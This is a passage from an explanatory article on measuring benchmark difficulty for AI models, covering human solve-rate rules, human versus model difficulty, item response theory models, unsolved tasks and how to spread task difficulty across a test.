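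"100% solvable" means that every game has a solution some people can find without help, while "42% solved" is the chance that a typical tester completes a typical game. The 42% figure can understate how well people did, because a player who misses one level fails the whole game. On the game that only two of 14 players completed, ten finished at least six of its nine levels.

A keep-or-drop rule also has a chance element. Suppose a fraction $p$ of people can solve a task, and $n$ people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

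$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The chance that a task stays in the benchmark is one minus the chance that no tester solves it, minus the chance that exactly one does. With ten testers and a task that 20% of people can solve, this is $1 - 0.107 - 0.268$, or about 62%. Such a task is therefore more likely to stay in the benchmark than to be removed, even though four out of five people fail it. The table gives the chance of keeping easier and harder tasks.

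| Share of people who can solve the task | 2 testers | 10 testers | 20 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 1% | 9% | 26% |
| 10% | 1% | 26% | 61% |
| 20% | 4% | 62% | 93% |
| 50% | 25% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 64% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The rule's strictness depends on the number of testers. With two testers, both must succeed, and the rule drops about a third of the tasks that 80% of people can solve. With 20 testers, it keeps most tasks that only one person in ten can solve. Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so the rule was stricter for some puzzles than for others. The rule also becomes more lenient when designers revise a rejected task and test it again, as the foundation does with its games. A task that 20% of people can solve has an 86% chance of passing within two rounds of ten testers, even if the revision makes it no easier.

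Tasks that pass also look easier than they are, because the rule favours those that happened to get good testers. If 20% of people can solve a task and it passes with ten testers, its measured solve rate will be about 28% on average. To avoid this bias, a builder can choose the tasks with one group of people and measure the baseline with another.

The two-solver rule is good at showing that a task is solvable. Two people who independently draw the same large grid have almost certainly found the same rule, and a puzzle with a broken answer key would rarely pass. The rule is a poor test of whether a task is easy for most people. To test that, a builder could require five solvers out of ten, which would keep a task that 20% of people can solve only about 3% of the time, and one that 60% can solve about 83% of the time. Solvability and average accuracy can differ widely. In *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang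 and Wang, 2026), a set of 200 ARC-style puzzles based on real objects and physical phenomena, the two-solver measure gives 96%, while average human accuracy is 69%.

A task that nobody solves isn't necessarily impossible. Nobody in H-ARC solved five of the evaluation puzzles, but only about ten people tried each one, though *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) describes them as puzzles on which "948 humans fail". If 20% of people can solve a puzzle, all ten people who try it will fail about 11% of the time. AI systems solved four of the five puzzles.

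### Completion times, ratings and comparisons

Measuring solve rates takes many people and does little to distinguish tasks that everyone solves. Completion time can separate those tasks, because one may take a minute and another an hour, but it can include more than thinking. LeGris and colleagues found that people spent an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds per try on training puzzles and 6 minutes 39 seconds on evaluation puzzles. People spent much of this time drawing the answer cell by cell. When the researchers counted only pauses of more than five seconds on successful puzzles, as a rough measure of thinking, the averages fell to 66 and 97 seconds.

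The ARC Prize Foundation says that people need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The first number is far below any time reported in H-ARC, but close to the 36 seconds that participants took before their first action in Johnson and colleagues' study. The second is almost twice the 2.7 minutes that Chollet and colleagues measured. The tenfold difference between the benchmarks is therefore doubtful and may come from timing different parts of the work.

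Timing skilled people on long tasks is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method that predicts human completion times from AI models' results, after calibration on tasks with known human times. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how closely human completion time tracks difficulty for models, which varies with the kind of task.

Expert ratings take even less time to collect, since one specialist can label hundreds of tasks in a day. But experts can misjudge which tasks are hard for other people or for models. Kordi and colleagues found that experts' labels of easy, medium and hard for a set of school science questions were only weakly related to difficulty for models. Counting the reasoning steps in a solution is more objective, but the count correlated moderately with model difficulty on one set of mathematics problems (0.49) and not at all on another (−0.08).

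Comparing tasks in pairs avoids the problem that one rater's "hard" is another's "medium". A judge sees two tasks and says which is harder, and a statistical model turns many such judgements into a single scale. Suppose judges pick task A as harder than task B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and pick B as harder than C equally often. A common version of the model multiplies these odds and predicts that judges will pick A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Judges therefore don't have to compare all 4,950 possible pairs in a set of 100 tasks. But the scale still records opinions about difficulty, and a task that looks easy may have a trap in it.

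Some researchers have AI models judge difficulty instead of people. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) had 12 models rate exam questions from 0 to 100, and seven of them also compared pairs of questions. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to check whether the answer depended on which question came first, a precaution that is also needed with human judges.

AI ratings are so far a poor substitute for testing people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to predict how hard exam questions had been for real students. The rank correlation between the predictions and the students' results averaged 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. The stronger models tended to underestimate how much students struggle.

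### Do people and models find the same tasks hard?

In 2024, tasks that were harder for people seemed to be harder for models too, with some exceptions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested 32 models on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing jobs. It scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected the average person to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and "ngiotuq" scored 50. For almost every model and type of question, accuracy fell as this score rose.

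But no model was fully reliable even on the easiest questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% right at the simplest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The models in this study are now old, and none worked through a problem at length before answering. The human difficulty scale was also partly guesswork, because it recorded how hard people expected questions to be.

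Li and colleagues avoided that last problem by using results from real examinations, with more than 300 medical students per question in one of their four sets. They gave the questions to their 21 models and estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right. The rank correlation between these estimates and the questions' difficulty for students was 0.13 for the medical licensing questions, about 0.3 for two sets of verbal questions, and 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test.

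The low medical figure is mostly a ceiling effect. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students, which left little difference in difficulty to compare. Medical exams are hard for people partly because there is so much to remember, which is much less of a problem for a model trained on the textbooks. Agreement was much better on the questions that students found easiest. Most models failed no more than 1.3% of these in any of the four sets.

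That pattern does not carry over to tasks that involve more than answering a written question. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer jobs, such as work across several programs, and measures human difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76% were also hard for the agents, compared with 57% of the medium tasks and 44% of the easy ones. The paper attributes the agents' difficulty with so many of the easy tasks to the demands of reading a screen and interacting with it, which people hardly notice.

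Within a single field, human time also predicts model difficulty better at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A benchmark builder who wanted a spread of difficulty for models would therefore get almost none from 5-, 10- and 20-minute tasks.

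Human difficulty ratings and model performance tend to agree best in mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) compared human ratings of mathematics problems with the average accuracy of 35 models and found a rank correlation of −0.52, meaning that models tended to do worse on problems that people rated harder. This correlation is moderate, but far too weak to predict how models will do on a particular problem.

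Noise in the human data makes the agreement between models and people look weaker than it is. With ten people per task, as in H-ARC, chance accounts for over a third of the variance in solve rates. Even if models found exactly the same puzzles hard as people do, the correlation with the measured human solve rates could not be much above 0.8. Johnson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between human accuracy and the success of the 2020 program on their 40 puzzles, which is well below that limit. Noise explains little of the weak agreement on the medical questions, because hundreds of students answered each one.

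Because this agreement is weak, human testing can't ensure that test sets are equally hard for models. Chollet and colleagues divided the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets whose average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point, but one set might still be harder for models than another.

People and models can still fail in similar ways. In 2024, LeGris and colleagues found that people's wrong grids differed substantially from those of two AI systems of the time. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked at the errors of newer reasoning models. For each wrong answer, they had a language model make small edits to a correct program for the puzzle, and kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid. They could reproduce about half of the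 errors this way, both for people and for models.

People and models both tended to follow rules that were simpler than the right one, or that fitted only some of the examples. Models that reasoned for longer made these mistakes to a different degree than models that reasoned less, so their similarity to people depends partly on how long they reason. In 1.7% of the human errors that the method could reproduce, the person's rule fitted every example but still gave the "wrong" answer. That rule was arguably as good as the designer's, and the fault may lie with the puzzle. People and models may differ most in the other half of the errors, which no small edit could explain.

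## Estimating how hard tasks are for models

Human ratings and human solve rates predict poorly how hard a task is for models, so a benchmark builder has to run models on the tasks. This produces a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for success or failure. The simplest measure of a task's difficulty is its failure rate, the share of zeros in its column.

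A task's failure rate depends on which models were tested. If half of a group of weak models solve one task and half of a group of strong models solve another, both tasks have a 50% failure rate, but the second is harder. This problem arises whenever a builder adds tasks to an old benchmark and runs only current models on them. Differences in difficulty are also harder to see in failure rates near the ends of the scale. The odds of solving a task with a 98% failure rate are about four times the odds of solving one with a 99.5% failure rate, though the rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

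### One scale for models and tasks

Item response theory handles both problems by giving each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest version, the *one-parameter model* (or Rasch model), the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty, measured in *logits*. A model solves a task at its own level 50% of the time, a task one logit easier 73% of the time, and a task one logit harder 27% of the time. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The invented weak, middling and strong systems in the earlier tables follow this formula, with abilities of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The medium tasks have difficulty 0, and the very hard tasks have difficulty 5.

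This example uses five invented models and four tasks. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that a long earlier test has already established the models' abilities.

| Model | Ability | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of solvers | | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
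| Estimated difficulty | | −1.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | ? |

The best estimate of a task's difficulty is the value at which the formula predicts as many successes as the models had. Two of the five models solved task B. If its difficulty were 0, the models' chances of solving it would be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, which add up to 2.5 successes, so the task must be harder than that. A difficulty of 1 gives only 1.7 successes. At 0.6, the chances are 7%, 17%, 35%, 60% and 80%, which add up to 2.

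This estimate is very rough, with a standard error of 1.1 logits (one divided by the square root of the sum of $P(1-P)$ over the five models). The plausible range for task B therefore runs from about −1.6 to 2.7, wider than the gap between the weakest model and the strongest. Exam boards have far more test-takers. In a set of student exam questions described in *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the median question had 2,155 responses, and the median standard error was 0.05 logits.

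The models' abilities usually aren't known in advance, so the software estimates abilities and difficulties together. One way is to start from a rough guess at the abilities, find the difficulties that fit them, find the abilities that fit those difficulties, and repeat until the estimates barely change. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to choose a zero point. For example, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) sets the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation of the abilities to 1. A difficulty of 2 in one study therefore can't be compared directly with a difficulty of 2 in another.

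In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) work from known abilities, as in the example, to add new tasks to an existing scale. They run the original models on each new task and solve for its difficulty, leaving all other estimates unchanged.

### A task that nobody solves

Nobody solved task D, so its difficulty should be the value at which the formula predicts zero successes. No such value exists.

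| Assumed difficulty of task D | Expected number of solvers | Chance that all five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 99.9% |

The fit keeps improving as the assumed difficulty of task D rises, so the estimate is infinite. The five failures only set a lower limit of about 0.7, because below that difficulty the chance of all five models failing would be under 5%. That limit is lower than the estimate for task C, so the failures don't show that D is harder than C. If each model had tried 16 times and always failed, the lower limit would be about 4, two logits above the strongest model, but there would still be no upper limit. The next model might be able to solve task D, or the task might be impossible.

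A single success can change a difficulty estimate a lot. If model 5 had solved task D, the task's estimated difficulty would have dropped from infinity to 1.9, the same as task C's.

Likewise, if a model fails every task, the best estimate of its ability is minus infinity, and item response theory cannot rank two such models. Scores just above zero are not much better. If all of ARC-AGI-2's tasks were equally hard, the gap between the lowest and highest of the seven scores from May 2025 (0.9% and 3.0%) would be 1.2 logits, a large difference in ability, but the standard error of the gap would be about 1.1 logits. Statistically, a test can be too hard because it produces almost no successes from which to estimate gaps in ability, even if those gaps are large.

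Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem with real data in *OpenGameEval*, a benchmark that tests AI agents on jobs inside Roblox Studio, a program for making video games. They gave 84 tasks to 13 models, with 16 attempts each, and six of the tasks were not solved by any model. All the tasks are possible, since a human-written solution to each one passes the automatic checks.

To keep the estimates finite, Turkel and colleagues used a Bayesian fit, which combines the results with a *prior*, an assumption about how widely difficulties are likely to vary. The six unsolved tasks had an estimated difficulty of about 2.3 with a fairly narrow prior and about 11.8 with a much wider one. The other parameters of these tasks also changed with the wider prior, so a model with an ability of 1 would have less than one chance in a thousand of solving them under either prior. The order of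 the 84 tasks hardly changed between the two fits (the rank correlation was 0.999), so the ranking is usable, but the difficulty value of an unsolved task comes from the prior.

Other researchers remove such tasks before fitting. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, dropped the questions that all 30 of their models solved or all failed, which were only 2% of the 35,550 questions. Land and Bikel capped difficulty at 2 and dropped the 8% of tasks on which every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. These choices are sensible when unsolved tasks are rare, but on a benchmark where models fail nearly everything, dropping such tasks would remove most of the benchmark.

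### Discrimination, guessing and feasibility

Sun and colleagues argue that difficulty should depend on how capable the successful models are as well as how many there are. When every model tries every task, however, the one-parameter model's difficulty estimates depend only on how many models succeeded. Task B would have the same estimated difficulty if models 1 and 2 had solved it instead of models 3 and 5. In this case, the one-parameter model ranks tasks in the same order as their failure rates, but it spaces them more sensibly. It can also compare tasks tried by different sets of models.

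The *two-parameter model* takes account of who succeeded by giving each task a *discrimination* $a$, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

If a task's discrimination is 1, a model whose ability is one logit below the task's difficulty has a 27% chance of success, and a model one logit above it has a 73% chance. With a discrimination of 3, the chances are 5% and 95%, so a single result separates weaker models from stronger ones much more clearly. With a discrimination of 0, every model has a 50% chance, so the task doesn't help tell them apart.

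Seven tasks in OpenGameEval had especially high discrimination, meaning that they separated strong models from weak ones well. Each had a requirement that the prompt implied but did not state. For example, one task asked the agent to turn a city's lights on and off according to the time of day, which implied a cycle of day and night. Only 14% of attempts passed. Among the 22 tasks of medium difficulty, discrimination had almost no relation to the solve rate. A task that half the models solve may therefore still discriminate poorly, because the successes may be spread almost at random between strong and weak models.

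Very low discrimination also makes the difficulty estimate unstable. Some software fits the straight line $c\theta + \beta$ inside the formula and then calculates the difficulty as $-\beta/c$. If $c$ is 0.01, a change in $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.05 moves the difficulty from −2 to −5. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one such question can dominate a subject's average difficulty. In its analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the three subjects with the lowest average discrimination were all in mathematics, so their difficulty estimates are among the least reliable.

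On a four-choice question, even a very weak model is right about a quarter of the time. The *three-parameter model* allows for this by setting a lower limit on the chance of success. If the limit is 25%, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

Estimating that limit from results is hard, because only weak test-takers who get the question wrong provide evidence about it. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes a question that 97.4% of test-takers answered correctly, where the estimated limit was 0.61 but the true value was 0.2. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the limit at chance, but that can also be wrong, since a tempting wrong option can push weak models below chance.

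The *four-parameter model* adds an upper limit $d$ to the lower limit $c$:

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

If $d$ is 0.7, even an extremely able model fails the task 30% of the time. Land and Bikel recount that Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues used this upper limit in 2021 as a "feasibility" score to filter unsolvable questions out of language benchmarks. Their paper, *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, helped to bring item-by-item analysis into AI evaluation, and later audits estimate the same difficulty, discrimination and feasibility parameters.

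Feasibility creates an ambiguity that matters most for hard benchmarks. If strong models keep failing a task, the software can give it either a high difficulty or a low upper limit, and both may fit the results equally well. Land and Bikel point out that a low limit can mean that the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the task is beyond the best models.

### What the audits found

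Audits of established benchmarks mostly found that they were too easy for the strongest models, the opposite of ARC-AGI-2's problem. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied the four-parameter model to results from 12 models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. The strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities above 3, but even the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1. With a discrimination of 1, no guessing and full feasibility, a model whose ability is two logits above a task's difficulty solves it 88% of the time. The best models at the time were therefore near the ceiling of these benchmarks.

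The separation between top models was correspondingly weak. The researchers compared rankings based on all the questions with a ranking from two public leaderboards where people vote for the better answer. The rank correlation was 0.64 with weak models included but 0.24 without them. The second figure is based on few models, so a handful of reversed pairs could change it considerably. People's votes reflect style and usefulness as well as correctness.

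The gap between abilities and difficulties may be partly an artefact of the four-parameter model. The science benchmarks GPQA and TheoremQA had some of the lowest feasibility scores, which the researchers attribute to vague or badly designed questions. But some of those questions may have been too hard for all 12 models. If so, the fit would have counted their difficulty as low feasibility, making the benchmarks look easier than they are.

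*GIM* (2026) describes a newer benchmark of 820 questions that combine several kinds of thinking. The strongest model set-up had an ability of about 1.6, and many questions were harder than that, so stronger models could still score higher. For nearly all models, the amount of text per question, including the model's own output, rose roughly exponentially with the question's estimated difficulty. The difficulty estimates came only from right and wrong answers, so this is independent evidence that they reflect something real about the questions.

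Sun and colleagues did the broadest study, with 25 benchmarks in seven fields, including mathematics, coding and medicine. For most of these benchmarks, they ran 12 models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times on each task. To choose the models, they ranked candidates using a public leaderboard, divided the ranking into intervals and took one model from each, plus a few extra from the top and bottom. For the tests of AI agents, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They found that many of the benchmarks have *coverage gaps*, stretches of the difficulty scale with no tasks.

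How useful an audit is depends a lot on which models take the test. If only strong models take an easy test, most questions have no failures, so their estimated difficulties go to minus infinity. *Lost in Benchmarks?* added four weaker models for this reason. A very hard benchmark needs models strong enough to solve some of its tasks, and those may not exist yet.

### Where the estimates go wrong

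Most audits use few models by the standards of educational testing. Land and Bikel had 114 models and 20,986 questions, enough to test what happens with fewer models. They used item response theory to search for wrong answer keys. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious questions had wrong keys, according to labels from a strong AI model. This fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Running the same few models many more times gives a more precise estimate of how hard a task is for those models, but it can't show how other models would do.

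The estimates also depend on which models are used. Zhang and colleagues found that difficulties estimated from company-owned models alone had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those estimated from all 30 of their models. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the correlation was 0.96. Both correlations are inflated because each group was also part of the full set.

A more basic problem is that a single scale assumes that all models find the same tasks hard. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this by ordering six models from weakest to strongest on a benchmark and collecting 20 answers per question from each. They flagged a question if stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. They repeated this with a second family of models and with a mixed group. If stronger models did at least as well as weaker ones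 on every question, they would expect to flag at most about 5% of questions. The table shows the share they flagged.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA (facts) | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9% | 4% | 28% |
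| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8% | 4% | 7% |

A single difficulty scale fits the MATH questions quite well but the GPQA questions badly. GSM8K looks sound within the Qwen2.5 family, but its share of flagged questions is about seven times as high in the mixed group. Models from one family probably share strengths and weaknesses, so the same questions are hard for them. An audit that uses only one family can therefore overstate how well a single scale fits a benchmark.

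The top five models on OpenGameEval each succeeded on 51% to 52% of attempts, but they had different strengths. If they had been equally good at the same things, about 47 of the 84 tasks would have been solved most of the time by at least one of them, and about 37 by all five. The actual numbers were 58 and 27. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 13 models on tasks that involved writing code and eighth on tasks that involved changing the game scene directly. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked fifth on the code tasks and first on the scene tasks. A single ability score would hide that difference, and the estimated difficulty of each task depends on which kind of model is more common in the sample.

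About four fifths of the variation in ability among the 13 models was between the four companies that made them, and versions from the same company differed little. The models therefore provide much less information than 13 independent test-takers would, so Turkel and colleagues treat their fit as a diagnostic tool, not a precise measurement.

Occasionally, weak models solve a task that strong ones fail. In the two-parameter model, such a task has a *negative discrimination*. A likely cause is a wrong answer key, which marks strong models' correct answers as wrong. It can also happen when weak models guess and strong ones agree on a plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel suspect this explains six GPQA questions that their method flagged even though they had passed expert checks. Some software, such as that used for the OpenGameEval fit, doesn't allow negative discrimination, so it would never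 reveal such a task.

### Rating what a task demands

All these methods require that models have tried the tasks and that some models have succeeded. The alternative is to rate a task on what it requires of whoever tries to solve it. *General Scales* provides 18 rating guides, or *rubrics*, for doing this. Eleven cover abilities such as logical or spatial reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how much time it takes. Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5+", with a description and three example tasks for every level.

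The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the consensus averaged 0.86 across the scales. An unsolved task gets a rating the same way as any other, so its estimated difficulty stays finite.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its solve rate against the level of the tasks. They use only tasks that demand more on that scale than on the others, so a failure is probably due to a lack of that ability. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3, based on roughly 3,800 questions, of which it solved 62%. The researchers calculate that adding many copies of the level-5 questions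 would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change the ability estimate either, unlike in item response theory.

The ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success from the question's ratings on the 18 scales and a rating of how hard its answer is to guess. In their paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, they report that this method made better predictions than rival methods on kinds of task, and whole benchmarks, that the programs had not seen in training.

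On the kinds of question in its training data, the program was about as good as the best rival at predicting which questions a model would solve, though its estimated chances matched the actual success rates considerably better. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, its predictions were substantially better than the best rival's. The researchers attribute this to rival methods relying on features of the training questions that are little help with new ones, while the demand ratings apply to a wide variety of tasks.

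The rubrics also reflect their authors' ideas of what makes a task hard. The question about driving to a car wash 50 metres away might get low ratings on most of the scales, although many models get questions like it wrong. The first version covers only text, so it would need extending to rate puzzles that people see as coloured grids. The top level, "5+", covers everything from level 5 upwards. If every task in a benchmark is rated 5+, the ratings show that the benchmark is very demanding but don't distinguish tasks just beyond today's models from tasks far beyond them.

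## Choosing how to spread the difficulty

After putting models and candidate tasks on one scale, a builder chooses which tasks to include. Exam designers follow the rule that a task is most useful for measuring people whose ability is close to its difficulty. This is why very hard benchmarks separate models so poorly, and a builder can use the rule to calculate how many tasks a comparison will take.

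### Why matched tasks give the most information

When a model is almost certain to fail a task, a tester learns very little from its failure. A success would be informative but almost never happens. If the model has an even chance of succeeding, either result is informative.

The one-parameter model turns this into a number. When ability rises slightly, the chance of success $p$ rises by $p(1-p)$ times as much. The result of a single attempt also varies by luck, and its variance is $p(1-p)$ too. A task's *information* is the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which leaves

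$$I = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

Information adds up over the tasks in a test. The standard error of the model's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information.

| How far the task is above the model's ability | Chance of success | Information | Tasks needed to equal ten matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits (matched) | 50% | 0.250 | 10 |
| 1 logit | 27% | 0.197 | 13 |
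| 2 logits | 12% | 0.105 | 24 |
| 3 logits | 5% | 0.045 | 55 |
| 4 logits | 2% | 0.018 | 142 |

One task matched to ability therefore gives about as much information as fourteen that are four logits too hard. Tasks that are too easy lose value at the same rate. Wright and Stone (1999), in *Information Function and Misfit Sensitivity*, rate tasks within two logits of a person's ability as good or excellent for measuring it, and tasks more than four logits away as having virtually no value.

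Suppose two models are one logit apart, and both take 100 tasks of equal difficulty. The table shows what happens as the tasks get harder.

| Difficulty of the tasks | Weaker model | Stronger model | Lead in standard errors | Tasks needed for a lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the models | 38% | 62% | 3.6 | 32 |
| 2 logits above the weaker model | 12% | 27% | 2.7 | 54 |
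| 3 logits above | 5% | 12% | 1.9 | 117 |
| 4 logits above | 1.8% | 4.7% | 1.2 | 290 |

The stronger model solves more than twice as many of the hardest tasks as the weaker one, but out of 100 such tasks that is about five versus two. A benchmark builder gets the same precision from 32 tasks of well-chosen difficulty as from 290 very hard ones.

Wright (1990), in *What is Information?*, converts a test's precision into the number of perfectly matched tasks that would give the same precision. That number is four times the test's total information. For a model that scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, as o3-mini and o3 both did, all 120 tasks gave no more information about its ability than about 14 matched tasks would have. For a model that scored 0.9%, they gave no more than about four would have.

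### Bunched or spread out

The earlier example of six invented generations of one system illustrates the rule for a benchmark that has to last. Their abilities run from −1.5 to 6 in steps of 1.5 logits. Suppose the builder has 100 tasks and can either give them all a difficulty of 2.25, the middle of that range, or spread their difficulties evenly across it.

| Generation | Score, bunched test | Score, spread test | Standard error of ability, bunched | Standard error of ability, spread |
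|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9% | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 10% | 23% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 32% | 41% | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 68% | 59% | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 98% | 91% | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Scores on the spread test rise in fairly even steps, which matches how the system improved. The bunched test is better for the middle two generations, where the spread test would need about 74% more tasks to match it. The bunched test is much worse at the two ends, where it would need about three times as many tasks to match the spread test.

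Centering the tasks on the right difficulty matters more than spreading them out, though. Even the bunched test in the table can roughly place all six generations, because its tasks are in the middle of their range. The very hard test in the earlier example was just as bunched, with every task at a difficulty of 5, but its standard error for the first generation is 2.6 logits, which is more than the distance between the first and second generations.

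According to Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, exam designers often try to maximize a standard measure of reliability, and the easiest way is to choose questions of average difficulty that separate people sharply. In a small simulation, such tests gave people far from the average biased scores with large errors. AI benchmarks also differ in how wide a range of ability they measure well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, fits a curve to each benchmark that predicts its score from a model's general capability. It expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly, while those with shallower curves separate models over a wider range. Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, compare a benchmark to a measuring instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range.

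In *Best Test Design and Self-Tailored Testing*, Wright and Douglas tell examiners to write down their guesses of the average ability of the people they will test, and of how widely that ability varies, before choosing any questions. The average difficulty of the questions should equal the average ability, and the difficulties should cover about four standard deviations of ability. The number of questions should be between 4/SE² and 9/SE², where SE is the standard error the examiner wants.

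Suppose a benchmark builder expects models with an average ability of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The tasks should then range in difficulty from −2 to 4. To measure each model to within 0.3 logits, the builder needs between 44 and 100 tasks. The information formula gives 74 for a model in the middle of the range. *Richard Woodcock's Test Construction Nomograph*, a chart for the same calculation, gives about 60 tasks for a range of four logits.

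Models near the edge of the range are harder to measure because there are tasks on only one side of them. *Measurement Precision, Test Construction and Best Test Design* recommends choosing the even spread that makes the largest standard error within the target range as small as possible. By that standard, the tasks should extend a little past the models. If the models lie between −3 and 3 logits, the best spread reaches about 1.2 logits beyond each end, which gives about 10% more information about a model at either end. For a benchmark meant to track progress, the target range should also include the models that developers are likely to build in the next few years.

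A wide spread of difficulties is wasteful if a test only has to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, designs a ten-question test to find students whose ability is below −1, so that they can get extra teaching. His first version has difficulties from −1.8 to 0. The second also has ten questions, but their difficulties lie between −1.2 and −0.8 and their discrimination is higher. The redesign raises the information at the cut-off from about 3.5 to 7.9, by the formula for the two-parameter model, $a^2p(1-p)$.

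Setting a task at the right difficulty matters more when its discrimination is high. When difficulty matches the model's ability, a task with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1. If both tasks are four logits too hard, the task with a discrimination of 2 gives less than a tenth as much information as the other.

### Guessing makes hard questions worse

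If a model can guess the right answer, a success is weaker evidence of ability. Baker gives the adjusted formula, in which $P$ is the chance of success including guesses, $c$ is the chance of a lucky guess and $a$ is the discrimination:

$$I = a^2\,\frac{1-P}{P}\left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2$$

In his example, a question has a difficulty of 1, a discrimination of 1.5 and a 20% chance of a lucky guess. It gives 0.14 units of information about a person with an ability of 0, compared with 0.34 if guessing were impossible.

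Guessing reduces the information a question gives, and the loss is far greater for very hard questions. A four-choice question with a discrimination of 1 gives 0.15 instead of 0.25 when its difficulty matches the model's ability. Guessing also lowers the best difficulty slightly, to about 0.3 logits below the model's ability. When the question is four logits too hard, guessing cuts the information from 0.018 to 0.0009, because almost every correct answer is a guess. A hundred such questions give less information than one matched question. A very hard benchmark should therefore ask for answers that are almost impossible to guess, as ARC does by asking for grids.

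### How 25 benchmarks spread their difficulty

Sun and colleagues, who audited 25 benchmarks, describe a benchmark as a distribution of tasks over difficulty. Each of its $n$ tasks has a weight of $1/n$ at its own difficulty, and a model's score is its average success rate across the tasks. Two models may be nearly tied on easy tasks and far apart on hard ones, so the gap between their scores depends on how many tasks of each kind the builder included.

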